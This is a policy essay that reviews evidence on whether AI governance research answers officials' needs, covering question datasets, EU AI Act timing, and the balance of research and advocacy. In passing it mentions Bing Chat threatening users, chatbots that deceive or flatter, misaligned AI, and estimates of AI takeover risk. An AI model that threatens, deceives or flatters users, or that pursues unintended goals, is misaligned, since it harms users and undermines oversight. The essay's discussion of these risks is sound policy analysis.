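Surveys like this depend on what officials say they would find useful. Osman and Cosstick (2022), in *Finding patterns in policy questions*, instead used 2,927 questions that 409 visitors submitted over ten years before meeting academics at the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. About 80% came from the public sector. They looked for seven subjects in the questions, including AI. Of the 951 questions that touched on exactly one of these subjects, 222 were about AI, more than for any other. So at least the officials who visited Cambridge were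 asking about AI before ChatGPT was released.

The most common questions, both overall and on AI, were about how to do something. About 32% of all the questions were requests for a plan, a tool or a way of measuring something. Another 18% were about causes and effects, and only 5% were requests for forecasts.

On this classification, Dafoe's question about what could spark and fuel an international AI race is about causes, whereas an official would be more likely to ask how to prevent one. It is difficult to prevent a race without some idea of what starts it, and Osman and Cosstick likewise argue that causal analysis is a means to practical answers. Causal questions are therefore relevant to officials, but somebody still has to use the answers to work out what measures to take. Judging by Maas's review, most of the field had not done so.

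In *Understanding UK policymakers' evidence needs through policy questions*, Osman and Cosstick (2025) repeated the exercise with 3,260 questions from 2019 to 2023. They added questions from a second fellowship scheme and from the lists of research interests that UK departments publish. About a third were again of the "how to" type. They also interviewed ten of the fellows. Six said their questions were meant as a starting point for exploring an issue, and only three had mainly wanted solutions. Five used the meetings to find out where they needed to revise or expand their own understanding.

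They had also applied to spend days talking to academics, which most officials never do. At Cambridge, a panel assessed applicants partly on whether their questions would interest academics, so the questions aren't a pure record of what government wanted. The classification is also rough. When two people sorted the same 1,224 questions using an earlier version of the scheme, they agreed exactly on only 48%, or 75% if overlapping categories count as matches.

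There is much less evidence about what officials who work on AI want from research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) measures which evidence different groups bring to US federal AI policymaking through public comments, and says that the demand side still needs investigation.

The closest evidence on this claim comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey, and *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) gives the details. The 70-question survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, and its 111 respondents included retired generals, former senior directors of the National Security Council and many serving officials. Over half thought that the risk of humans losing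 control of AI, with a possible catastrophe, was already at or above the level they considered acceptable. Seventy per cent said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the survey also found two more practical concerns, that the government cannot verify what the leading AI companies claim and that its dependence on their expertise could let the industry capture its regulators.

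These answers are about AI itself, so they don't show which papers the respondents would read, but they closely resemble the research agendas. Dafoe focused on extreme risks in 2018, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* includes the ability to verify claims about AI systems among its six capacities. By 2026, at least some officials shared the concerns behind the questions that critics say no official had asked.

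The survey cannot show that research contributed to this. It opened soon after Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model because of the model's hacking ability, and that restriction probably got more attention in national security circles than any paper. Also, 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, so they are a poor guide to what a typical congressional aide would ask.

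### Two communities

In 1979 the American social scientist Nathan Caplan gave the standard explanation of why researchers and officials misunderstand each other. He described them as "two communities" with different languages, values and rewards. As the National Research Council summarises the idea, scientists want a reliable and accurate understanding of the world, while policymakers want a practical response to a particular issue. Researchers tend to add complications and put off conclusions, but politicians want a simple lesson that leads to action.

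Even an excellent study can then answer the wrong question. A school district deciding whether to open charter schools cares less about how they perform nationally than about how they would perform under its own conditions. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that local relevance can matter as much to policymakers as rigour.

Caplan's account also explains why research can go unused even when academics and officials are capable, hardworking and well-meaning. Universities reward novelty and publication, so an academic gains little by working out which office should run a licensing scheme. Officials have few incentives to use science and may not state their objectives in terms that anyone could research.

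Almost any failure fits the account, and it gives no guidance on which of the many differences matters most. It may also exaggerate the separation between the two communities. *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?* draws on a survey of more than 2,000 Australian policy officials and 126 interviews with public servants. It found a range of interaction, with some officials valuing and using academic research more than others, and concluded that the picture of two communities may be misleading.

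It fits AI governance only partly. Some researchers move into government, as Buchanan did, and organisations like CAIP existed to carry ideas between the two groups. AI companies also form a large third group. Reuel and colleagues cite American data from 2017 showing that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government, while over 65% joined the private sector and more than 25% stayed in academia. An official who wants to know what a new model can do may therefore have to ask the company selling it, and better communication between universities and government would not change that.

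### Laws that assumed missing tools

Officials sometimes reveal what they need in the laws they write. In a position paper, Reuel and colleagues examined the EU's AI Act, two Chinese regulations, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and an earlier White House statement of AI principles. They looked for requirements that depend on technical tools, then compared those requirements with what the tools could do in 2024.

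The AI Act, for example, requires data with appropriate statistical properties and attention to possible biases. A developer has to define fairness before measuring bias, and no definition is universally accepted. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. For many kinds of risk, no evaluations existed, according to research that Reuel and colleagues cite. China requires providers of recommendation algorithms to stop "negative information" from spreading, but methods for keeping AI output within chosen values worked imperfectly, and users could get around them. The American order promoted techniques for detecting AI-generated content, but such content was difficult to detect without a watermark.

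This is good evidence of a later need, because these governments had committed themselves to things nobody knew how to do properly. It also casts some doubt on the idea that researchers should take their questions from officials. The texts show what officials wanted to achieve, but a researcher who waited for them to ask how to evaluate a model would have started only after they had made evaluation compulsory.

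The paper is less informative about governance agendas. Reuel and colleagues did not examine what governance researchers had been working on, so they cannot show that those researchers were working on the wrong questions. Most of the missing tools had to be built by engineers, so a political scientist who talked to the drafters every week could only have warned them that the tools were missing. The paper also uses illustrative requirements and does not count how many in each law were feasible, so it cannot show what share of the AI Act has this problem.

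They ended by promising a research agenda, and *Open Problems* followed in the same year, led by two of the same authors. Its list of problems therefore comes partly from reading what governments had already decided to do, which is a way to follow demand without waiting for a request.

### Research on AI in use

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five AI companies or six American universities. With the help of an AI model, they classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. They then searched the titles and abstracts of the full set for words linked to particular harms and settings, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright.

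Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers matched. Adjusted for how many of each paper's authors worked at the institutions in the sample, the company counts were 9 papers on medicine, 9 on finance and 2 on copyright. The universities had 36 on finance and 3 on copyright. The companies' safety research was mostly about aligning and testing models before release. The journal version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), says that attention to problems in deployed systems has waned as commercial pressures and concerns about existential risk took precedence.

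The percentages are shares of all the generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. A paper on faster training, for example, would have no reason to discuss hospitals. For the companies, the 4% is about 67 of 1,527 papers after the adjustment for authorship. The keyword search probably also missed some relevant work. The terms listed for medicine are hospitals, health insurance and clinicians, so a paper that mentions only patients might not count.

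A bigger problem with using these figures against the agendas is that Strauss and colleagues define "AI governance research" as technical and applied work on safety and reliability. Their sample also leaves out think tanks and Oxford, where Dafoe wrote his agenda. The study shows that eleven institutions published little with these keywords about harms from AI in use, not that people who study AI law and institutions neglected those harms.

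The authors didn't ask officials anything either. They inferred which topics mattered partly from lawsuits, including nearly 30 over copyright and several against Character.ai, a chatbot company accused of encouraging self-harm among teenagers. Lawsuits are a reasonable way to find real harms, but researchers were still deciding what policymakers need. Reuel and colleagues made a similar judgment from legal texts and concluded that the field should build tools for verification and testing. Both papers give well-argued answers about what to study next, but neither includes an official's opinion of those answers.

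Strauss and colleagues also attribute part of the gap to researchers' limited access to data, rather than to their taste. Companies hold the records of how people use their systems, and they have good reasons not to publish evidence that might be used to sue them. An academic who wants to know whether a chatbot makes teenagers dependent on it often cannot get the data. Strauss and colleagues propose tiered access, with limited samples for verified academics, more data for accredited auditors, and powers for regulators to demand the rest. If their explanation is right, part of the gap will remain until a government changes the rules, however closely researchers listen to officials.

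### Four-page briefs

In February 2026 the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting launched a competition that required researchers to write with a decision in mind. It supplied forecasts for five scenarios, on subjects such as the capabilities of AI agents, effects on the workforce and autonomous weapons. Entrants had to advise a named political leader on how to respond, setting out the main options and recommending one. They used a four-page template modelled on the advice that officials write.

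The organiser reasoned that an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. He divides the path to a decision into eight stages. First, somebody identifies an issue and outsiders draw attention to it. At the end, officials give the leader options, the leader chooses, and officials carry out the choice. He thinks most AI safety policy work stops after the first two stages. He says he has had great success going straight to the advice or the draft legislation, because an idea can get lost each time one group hands it to another.

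Judges with experience in national security, energy, international affairs and AI policy graded the competition's 29 entries. Notable entries included advice on India's exposure to a crash in the market for AI chips, British military doctrine on autonomous weapons, and preventing deaths from disease outbreaks linked to language models. The Swift Centre planned to help the best entrants get their advice to decision-makers, but it has not reported that any official used an entry.

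The Swift Centre's format makes research less abstract, but it does less to ensure that the research answers questions officials have asked, because the Centre chose the scenarios. An Indian minister who has never worried about a chip crash will find four pages on it easier to read than forty, but will still need to be persuaded that it matters. The emphasis on forecasts is also risky, because only about one in twenty of the Cambridge questions asked for one. The organiser argues that every policy already contains a forecast, since it depends on what will happen without the policy and how the policy would change that. Stating the forecast explicitly could prevent misunderstandings even if nobody requested it.

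Short briefs may also provide only some of what officials want from researchers. Most of the fellows Osman and Cosstick interviewed valued a chance to step back from daily work and see the bigger picture. A brief with three options and a recommendation does little to change how officials see an issue.

### What defenders reply

Defenders can point out that people need to know something about a subject before they can ask about it. Reuel and colleagues give the example of engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration who did not fully understand the flight-control software involved in the Boeing 737 crashes. The engineers misclassified the software as low-risk, so it did not get closer scrutiny. A researcher who took questions only from them would have had no reason to study it. Similarly, if most senior officials have never discussed catastrophic risk from AI, the fact that they haven't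 requested research on it shows very little about whether they need that research.

This reply is correct, but it can be used to defend bad research as well as good. Anybody can say that officials would want a paper if they understood its importance. Researchers could test this in an afternoon or two by explaining the problem to a few officials and seeing whether they ask for more. If the officials show no interest even after a good explanation, the researchers should probably worry. The test is less useful for needs that will arise in ten years, since an official may agree that a question is important but have no use for the answer yet.

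A related reply is that researchers who follow officials' demands also adopt their short time horizons. The Swift Centre's organiser complains that departments have limited capacity and tend to move from crisis to crisis. Departments' interests also change before many research projects finish. In Osman and Cosstick's later dataset, the share of questions about climate and the environment rose from 16% to 38% in five years, while interest in health and social welfare fell. They also found that departments repeatedly asked for the same kind of evidence on the same topics. They warn that officials may frame a question around the solution they expect, so that a faithful answer helps them solve the wrong problem.

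Still, officials sometimes ask about the distant future. The Cambridge researchers' own example of a "how to" question is what a country must do to achieve net zero, which will take decades. Researchers who aren't bound by officials' time horizons can also choose the wrong one. A scholar may spend five years on a problem that never arises without hearing any complaint, whereas an official who asks for something useless may at least hear about it from a minister.

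The remaining reply is that government caused part of the gap itself. From 1974, the Office of Technology Assessment gave members of the US Congress independent analysis on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, closed it in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding it and describes a Congress that is often confused about technology and has few trustworthy sources. He notes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members. Moran writes for a group that campaigns against corporate influence on government, so he is not a neutral judge of how well the old office worked. But research plausibly has less effect when nobody in the legislature has the job of reading it.

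The closure cannot explain all of the mismatch between researchers' work and officials' questions. British departments publish lists of questions they would like researchers to answer, so some of the mismatch in Britain must come from researchers who don't read the lists, or who read them and prefer their own questions. A shortage of expert staff also makes it more important for outsiders to supply research in a usable form.

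Even a revived Office of Technology Assessment would mostly help with questions that members of Congress already had. If a senator asked whether anyone can reliably test a model for dangerous abilities, the office could answer. Its staff would need the freedom to raise subjects themselves in order to bring up a problem that no member had noticed, and they would probably have to learn about it from researchers whom nobody had asked.

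## The claim that research came at the wrong time

A paper can be concrete and answer a question officials have, yet reach them at the wrong time. Critics disagree about whether the work came too late or too early. Some say research was too slow for the legislative calendar, so lawmakers settled points that nobody had studied properly. Others say researchers had few usable proposals when ChatGPT drew attention to AI in late 2022. Still others say advocates pushed for binding rules too early, before the dangers were visible enough to sustain political support.

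These critiques imply conflicting remedies. If research was slow, researchers should publish faster, and if proposals were missing, they should have drafted more before 2022. But if advocates moved too early, moving faster would have made things worse.

### The calendar of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a good test of the complaint about speed because its stages have exact dates. The European Commission proposes an EU law. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each adopt a position, and their negotiators then agree on a final text. Except for the date of ChatGPT's release, the dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Future of Life Institute's *Timeline of Developments* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024).

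| Date | Step | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal | 0 |
| 6 August 2021 | The public consultation closes | 3 |
| 13 May 2022 | France, chairing the Council, proposes rules for general-purpose AI | 12 |
| 1 June 2022 | Parliament's political groups reach their deadline for amendments | 13 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
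| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position | 19 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | 25 |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach agreement | 31 |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the agreed text | 34 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it | 37 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |

On most subjects, the Act moved slowly enough for researchers to keep up. The Commission received 304 submissions in its 2021 consultation, and Parliament's political groups proposed thousands of amendments the next year. A researcher who already studied biometric recognition, for example, had more than two and a half years to influence the text before negotiators settled it.

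General-purpose AI was a late addition to the EU AI Act. Six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, France had already proposed regulating systems that can do a wide range of tasks. The Council adopted its position only six days after the release, so ChatGPT is very unlikely to have shaped it. Parliament had longer to react, and its position included duties for generative models such as ChatGPT. A European Parliament (2023) progress note lists negotiating meetings in June, July, September and October 2023, and a three-day session in December produced the agreement.

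A researcher who began studying these models on the day ChatGPT appeared therefore had six and a half months before Parliament's vote and just over a year before the agreement. After that, there was little chance to influence the text, because lawmakers were voting on what had already been agreed while lawyers and linguists checked the wording.

Nobody seems to have measured how long AI governance papers typically take from question to publication, but a few examples suggest the range. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) went online in September 2024, and a journal published a heavily revised version ten months later. Strauss and colleagues released their study the year before its journal version appeared. Researchers can be much quicker when they skip the journal. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied to Bommasani and colleagues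 within five months. Their paper, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, came out in February 2025 and already took account of President Trump's decision in January to revoke Biden's executive order on AI.

Suppose a researcher began work on 1 December 2022, spent four months on a paper and put it online immediately. It would have appeared at the start of April 2023, before Parliament's vote. If the researcher had waited for a journal that took another ten months, it would have appeared in February 2024, nearly two months after the agreement. Journal publication can easily be too slow for a law like this. Researchers can avoid most of the delay by putting papers online first, but officials then have to judge them without peer review.

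Research that missed the agreement could also still inform later decisions. The Act called for codes of practice within nine months of its entry into force, which gave researchers on model testing another chance to contribute. In June 2026 the Council approved amendments to the Act that postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into products.

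Some early choices are much harder to change later. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that lawmakers attached the duties for general-purpose AI to models rather than to their developers, and did not let the regulator change this. It is now often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has created a new one, with its own duties under the Act. A paper comparing the two approaches would have been far more useful in early 2023 than it is now.

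### Whether any proposals were ready

A user called jcw made the complaint about missing proposals in *A lot of EA-orientated research doesn't seem sufficiently focused on impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people looking for the most effective ways to do good. The post is probably from early 2024, since one commenter treats OpenAI's video generator Sora as new. jcw thought that the months after ChatGPT's launch probably weren't the right time for governments to regulate AI, but still considered it a bad sign that, after so much money had gone into AI governance research, few if any viable proposals were ready for policymakers to use.

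The post names no organisations or papers because jcw did not want to antagonise anyone. Several commenters objected that this made the criticism impossible to check. Another commenter, who works on AI law and policy, said that off-the-shelf proposals don't really exist, and that they could not write a workable one either because there are so many factors to consider.

American crisis legislation suggests that the commenter was asking for too much. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post by gabsherm, gives the example of the 2008 bank rescue. Congress negotiated its terms largely around a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. Similarly, a federal commission on cybersecurity published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public, and Congress drew on them heavily for a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Both documents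 gave lawmakers something to negotiate over, though neither was a finished law.

By that lower standard, jcw was probably right about 2022 and 2023. The Center for AI Policy announced its model bill only in 2024, and a year later Green-Lowe still listed eleven policies without a usable draft. By 2026, gabsherm thought that the proposals existed but that researchers and advocates lacked the relationships to get them heard. gabsherm also admitted that the crisis laws came from relationships inside government. An outside researcher with the same three pages might have had no effect on the bank rescue.

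### The case that advocates moved too early

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, came to almost the opposite conclusion. Anton Leicht, then a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, wrote this in December 2024, after California's governor had vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and Trump had won the US election. Safety advocates had treated the attention that followed ChatGPT as one of Kingdon's policy windows, but Leicht thought this window had been too small for what they attempted.

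One of his reasons is that rules against future dangers immediately create paperwork for companies but don't tangibly improve anyone's life in the near term. This makes the rules unpopular and easy for opponents to attack.

He also thinks early warnings reduce advocates' credibility. Policy organisations usually hedged their warnings, but officials who heard them in short meetings remembered only the dire scenario. Leicht's example is AI-assisted biological weapons. Advocates had convinced some decision-makers that this risk was much more urgent than the evidence justified, and they lost credibility when studies found that current models posed little danger.

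The campaigns also tied safety advocates to allies and created organised opponents. In Europe, advocates mainly wanted the rules on general-purpose AI, but to save those rules they had to defend the whole Act, including parts that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which let critics portray the bill's supporters as wanting to slow AI down for their own benefit. Leicht expected the bill's opponents to be more effective next time because they now knew each other.

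Leicht would have used the policy window to build institutions, such as the AI Safety Institutes that Britain and the United States set up to study and test advanced models. These institutes met little resistance when they were new, built up expertise, and could make credible recommendations when the next window opened.

He says his argument depends on risks growing fairly smoothly, without sudden jumps that rule out big warning shots. Otherwise the better moment he wants advocates to wait for may never come. He also accepts that people who believed 2022 to 2024 was the only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder.

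So far, one prominent case fits his condition. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, which gave governments a clear warning before a disaster. But Winter and Bullock note that a company could probably have legally released such a model to the public without telling anyone. Governments got this warning because of a company's decision, and they can't count on every developer to make the same one.

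Later events support some of Leicht's other points less well. Early exaggeration about biological weapons evidently did not lead the national security practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey to dismiss that danger. California and New York also passed transparency laws for frontier AI after SB 1047 failed. But as Miles Brundage complained in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* (2026), industry lobbying weakened both laws considerably, which is roughly what Leicht had feared.

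Institutions have not been safe either. According to gabsherm, the US government restructured its AI Safety Institute and narrowed its mission. Leicht had warned that something like this could happen because the institute was tied to Biden's contentious executive order. An institute with its own legislation might have fared better, but a new administration might have changed it anyway, and we can't tell which from a single case.

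Leicht gave a somewhat different explanation in *Powerless Predictions* (2025), arguing that people around AI safety were unusually good at forecasting the technology, but almost nobody turned their forecasts into political strategy. For example, advocates failed to anticipate that AI's growing economic value would make governments less willing to restrict it. This makes the timing problem partly a research problem, since somebody has to work out what officials will care about and when. But Leicht also blamed advocates for not foreseeing political polarisation, and forecasting what models can do does little to help predict which party will be in power.

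### Waiting for evidence

If advocates can be too early, they need some idea of how long to wait. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal policy" to address it. Their priorities in the meantime included research on risks, more transparency about how companies build AI, and tools for monitoring harm after release.

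Calls for evidence-based policy sometimes had a narrower purpose. Transformer noted in 2024 that many of the people making them doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe and opposed SB 1047. They implied that because there was no evidence of catastrophic risk yet, laws should not address it until more was known.

Casper and colleagues reply that requiring a high standard of proof can keep the evidence from appearing. Companies have much of the relevant information and choose what to release. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and a good record can mislead them about rare disasters, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it.

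Critics also note that defenders of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research for decades, partly to delay regulation. This history gives officials a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it cannot show that the evidence about AI is already good enough.

The most useful part of their paper distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition labeling requirement is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, though not always a decisive one. But they think poor understanding is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing information.

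They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five. The United States had adopted one, a government AI institute, and had proposed partial versions of two others. They argue that if a government sets a registration threshold badly, the worst result is unnecessary paperwork for some companies.

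That is convincing for registration, but some of the other measures would be more burdensome. Independent risk assessments need qualified people, and Brundage, whose organisation AVERI works on AI auditing, thinks there are too few to examine hundreds of companies rigorously. Another measure would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with its competitors', which could affect who pays damages. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that information from process rules may lead to stricter laws, but they answer that a democracy should not protect itself from knowing what it is consuming.

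They also accuse Bommasani and colleagues of hiding conflicts of interest, since five of the seventeen authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The article should have disclosed them, but they don't weaken its argument. The 2025 journal version did list such ties. It also urged governments to require more public disclosure, protect independent researchers and monitor harm from AI in use, and it warned that people have used calls for evidence to justify inaction. By then the two groups agreed on most of what governments should do first, but they still differed over how much proof a government needs before it imposes a burdensome rule against a harm that nobody has yet observed.

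Working faster would sometimes not help researchers. When a company holds the data they need and has no duty to share it, as with the usage records that Strauss and colleagues wanted, a law requiring the company to share it has to come before the research.

### Preparing for a date nobody knows

Political interest in AI safety can disappear quickly. As Jess Whittlestone pointed out in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* (2025), Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, but by early 2025 the series had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where the US vice president said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, an adviser at the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, suggests three ways to work when political interest is low.

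Advocates can try to increase interest, which requires evidence and arguments that officials or the public haven't already heard. They can also take the level of interest as fixed and look for measures that reduce AI risks while serving a goal the government already has. For example, a ministry worried about cyberattacks on power stations may pay for crisis planning that would also help with more extreme dangers. Whittlestone insists that the benefit to the government's existing goal must be genuine, so someone has to check that the plan would protect power stations. Infrastructure specialists are better suited to do this than AI theorists.

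Her third suggestion is to prepare for the next rise in interest by writing blueprints for regulation that cannot pass today. This needs the kind of detailed drafting that Green-Lowe wants. But his test is what officials have promised that month, and even a good blueprint might fail it for years. A few conversations with legislative staff could at least show whether the draft is workable.

Brundage is less willing to wait. In late 2024 he wrote that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025. When that did not happen, he argued that governments should triage, trying to prevent about 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that slower AI progress would have allowed. He isn't sure even this is possible. With auditing, he would rather make sure that the seventh most capable AI company has dealt with the biggest risks than spread the few qualified auditors across seventy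 companies.

He also objects to the common view in Washington that nothing can pass because Congress is broken or an election is near. If enough people believe this and stop trying, it becomes true. Leicht would reply that a failed attempt can make the next one less likely to succeed. The disagreement depends largely on how soon AI becomes dangerous, since political goodwill saved for 2028 is of little use if the worst harm happens in 2027.

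Triage needs research on priorities, though little new theory. Picking the most important fifth of the work requires comparing risks and estimating what each safeguard would achieve. Brundage's approach therefore still relies on some of the forecasting and risk analysis that Green-Lowe puts furthest from government action, though researchers would have to finish it in weeks.

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", a strategy in which governments prepare for many possible futures without committing to one. It assumes that transformative AI, with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution, could arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what this AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. Its military uses will make some government oversight unavoidable, and building the capacity for that oversight takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy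 regulation for now but spend almost without limit on building the capacity to regulate well.

They dislike early rules partly because of cases like the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote to deal with home taping. Personal computers soon made it mostly obsolete. They instead favor measures such as reports from developers to government, whistleblower protection, more testing of models, better security at AI companies, and a "reserve corps" of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

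They justify the spending by arguing that even a 5% chance of helping with something this important would be worth the money. That may be true, but the argument supports almost every measure on their list equally, so it doesn't help an agency decide what to do first. They also report that the EU and the United States struggle to hire AI experts, so agencies would still have to choose between measures even with a larger budget.

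Winter and Bullock also leave open when preparation should give way to regulation. They expect strict rules to become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but officials could argue for a year about whether that had happened. They do favour conditional rules that take effect when a specified event occurs, but choosing a suitable event requires tests that can reliably detect a dangerous ability. Researchers would have to develop those tests, and agree on what counts as a positive result, well before regulators need them. Much of this is the technical work that Reuel and colleagues set out in 2024.

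Preparing for a crisis takes a different kind of research. gabsherm recommends proposals short enough to start a negotiation but sound enough to survive expert criticism, along with clear descriptions of the problem that congressional staff have seen in advance. Much of the work is then keeping in touch with those staff. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht predicts a brief opening in Congress after the 2026 midterm elections. He says lawmakers will arrive with their own priorities, and advises researchers to work out the best version of a bill that politicians already want. For a child safety bill, that might mean tests for whether a chatbot deceives or flatters its users instead of age limits.

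No single organisation can prepare equally well for mass unemployment, a biological attack and a government takeover of AI companies. In *Powerless Predictions*, Leicht suggests that each organisation bet on one course of events and choose its staff, allies and proposals accordingly. An organisation that expects job losses to come first would work with unions for years so that, when the losses began, people would believe it cared about workers. If something else happened first, the organisation might become irrelevant, but Leicht considers this risk acceptable as long as others have made different bets. Funders would have to accept that most of these bets will fail. They would also have to keep paying for revisions, because AI can change enough to make a policy obsolete while it is being written.

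## Whether knowledge or political will is the scarcer resource

Even a well-timed proposal fails if nobody with power wants it. Some critics conclude that AI governance already has plenty of ideas and is short of people to promote them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers already know enough to say what governments and companies should do.
2. Governments and companies mostly aren't doing it.
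3. The main reason is that nobody has persuaded the people who decide.
4. So another hour or dollar achieves more in advocacy than in research.

The fullest recent version of this argument is Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), which builds on Green-Lowe's posts from the year before. Like Green-Lowe, Segerie has an interest in the conclusion, because he is executive director of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre that spends much of its time talking to officials. According to his CV (2026), he also initiated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for international limits on dangerous AI. He openly suggests that readers may see his position as either a conflict of interest or two years of data. It is probably both, which is a reason to trust his accounts of meetings more than his estimates of their value.

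### Counting researchers and advocates

In 2025 Green-Lowe tried to count everyone working on AI governance in the United States. He used organisations' websites, and sometimes LinkedIn, to classify people by job title. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as research staff, and government relations associates, communications directors and engagement specialists as advocates. He divided managers according to what their staff did, and support staff according to their organisation's mix of work. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 to 1. He was confident that the true ratio, by this method, was between 3 and 4 to 1.

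He left out government employees, most professors and students, people working on the technical side of AI safety, and groups that mainly recruit, raise funds or run conferences. He also left out anyone who seemed to oppose every kind of coordination on AI, so the count doesn't include lobbyists who oppose such coordination.

Some of his omissions affect the ratio. He excluded CAIP's ten staff because they were probably about to lose their jobs. He also excluded the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which mostly studies trends in AI capabilities, and groups based in Britain, although he thought much of their research applied to the United States. Three of the British groups, GovAI, Apollo Research and the Center on Long-Term Risk, together had 64 research positions.

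| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's estimate | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With CAIP's 10 staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| With Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| With the 64 British research positions | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| With Green-Lowe's allowance for part-time advocacy | about 180 | about 65 | 2.8 |

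The last row deals with the most obvious objection, that many researchers also talk to officials. Green-Lowe assumed that all researchers spend 10% of their time on this and are half as effective per hour as professionals. He reasoned that a part-timer gets little practice at pitching a bill and can't justify paying for an office near the Capitol or a database of congressional staff.

The 10% is a guess, and the ratio depends on it. A policy analyst at a Washington think tank may brief congressional staff every week and still count as a researcher. If researchers spent 30% of their time on advocacy and were as good at it as professional advocates, the ratio would be about 1.2 to 1. That is surely too generous, but outsiders can't easily work out a better figure because Green-Lowe did not publish his list. Some organisations worried about catastrophic risk prefer to look like ordinary think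 tanks, and others fear attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. Green-Lowe thought this discretion was a mistake, but he expected that a dispute over naming people would distract from his argument. He offered to consider sharing the list privately with people who gave their real names and a good reason.

### Known measures that nobody enforces

Segerie cites the 3.6 to 1 ratio and adds evidence for the earlier steps of the argument. One of his examples is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether an order is dangerous. Advocates have recommended screening for years, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan included it, but it was still not mandatory when he wrote in July 2026.

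The example shows that a good idea can go unused, but it fits poorly with the claim that decision-makers are unpersuaded. The officials who put screening into the Action Plan presumably thought it was a good idea. Something else stopped screening from becoming law, and more meetings to explain the danger might not remove that obstacle.

Segerie also cites SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk. Anthropic received the highest score, 35%, but a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score 59%. This supports Segerie's point that companies could do much better without new research. But even that hypothetical company would fall 41 percentage points short of a perfect score, and closing some of that gap may still require research.

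Segerie quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the danger from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Shlegeris has become much more pessimistic about whether companies will bother to take them. One reader recalled that his claim about the measures applied to AI of roughly human ability, not to superintelligence. Segerie accepts that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so his own claim that we know enough to act is about sensible first steps. He adds that taking them would show whether they were sufficient.

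He uses estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research to suggest how much political will could achieve. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues roughly as it is, and about 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. He later raised the lower figure to about 19%, which cuts the estimated reduction in risk from 84% to 58%. These are one person's guesses about the value of political will once it exists, and they don't estimate how much of it one more advocate would create.

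### What officials believe

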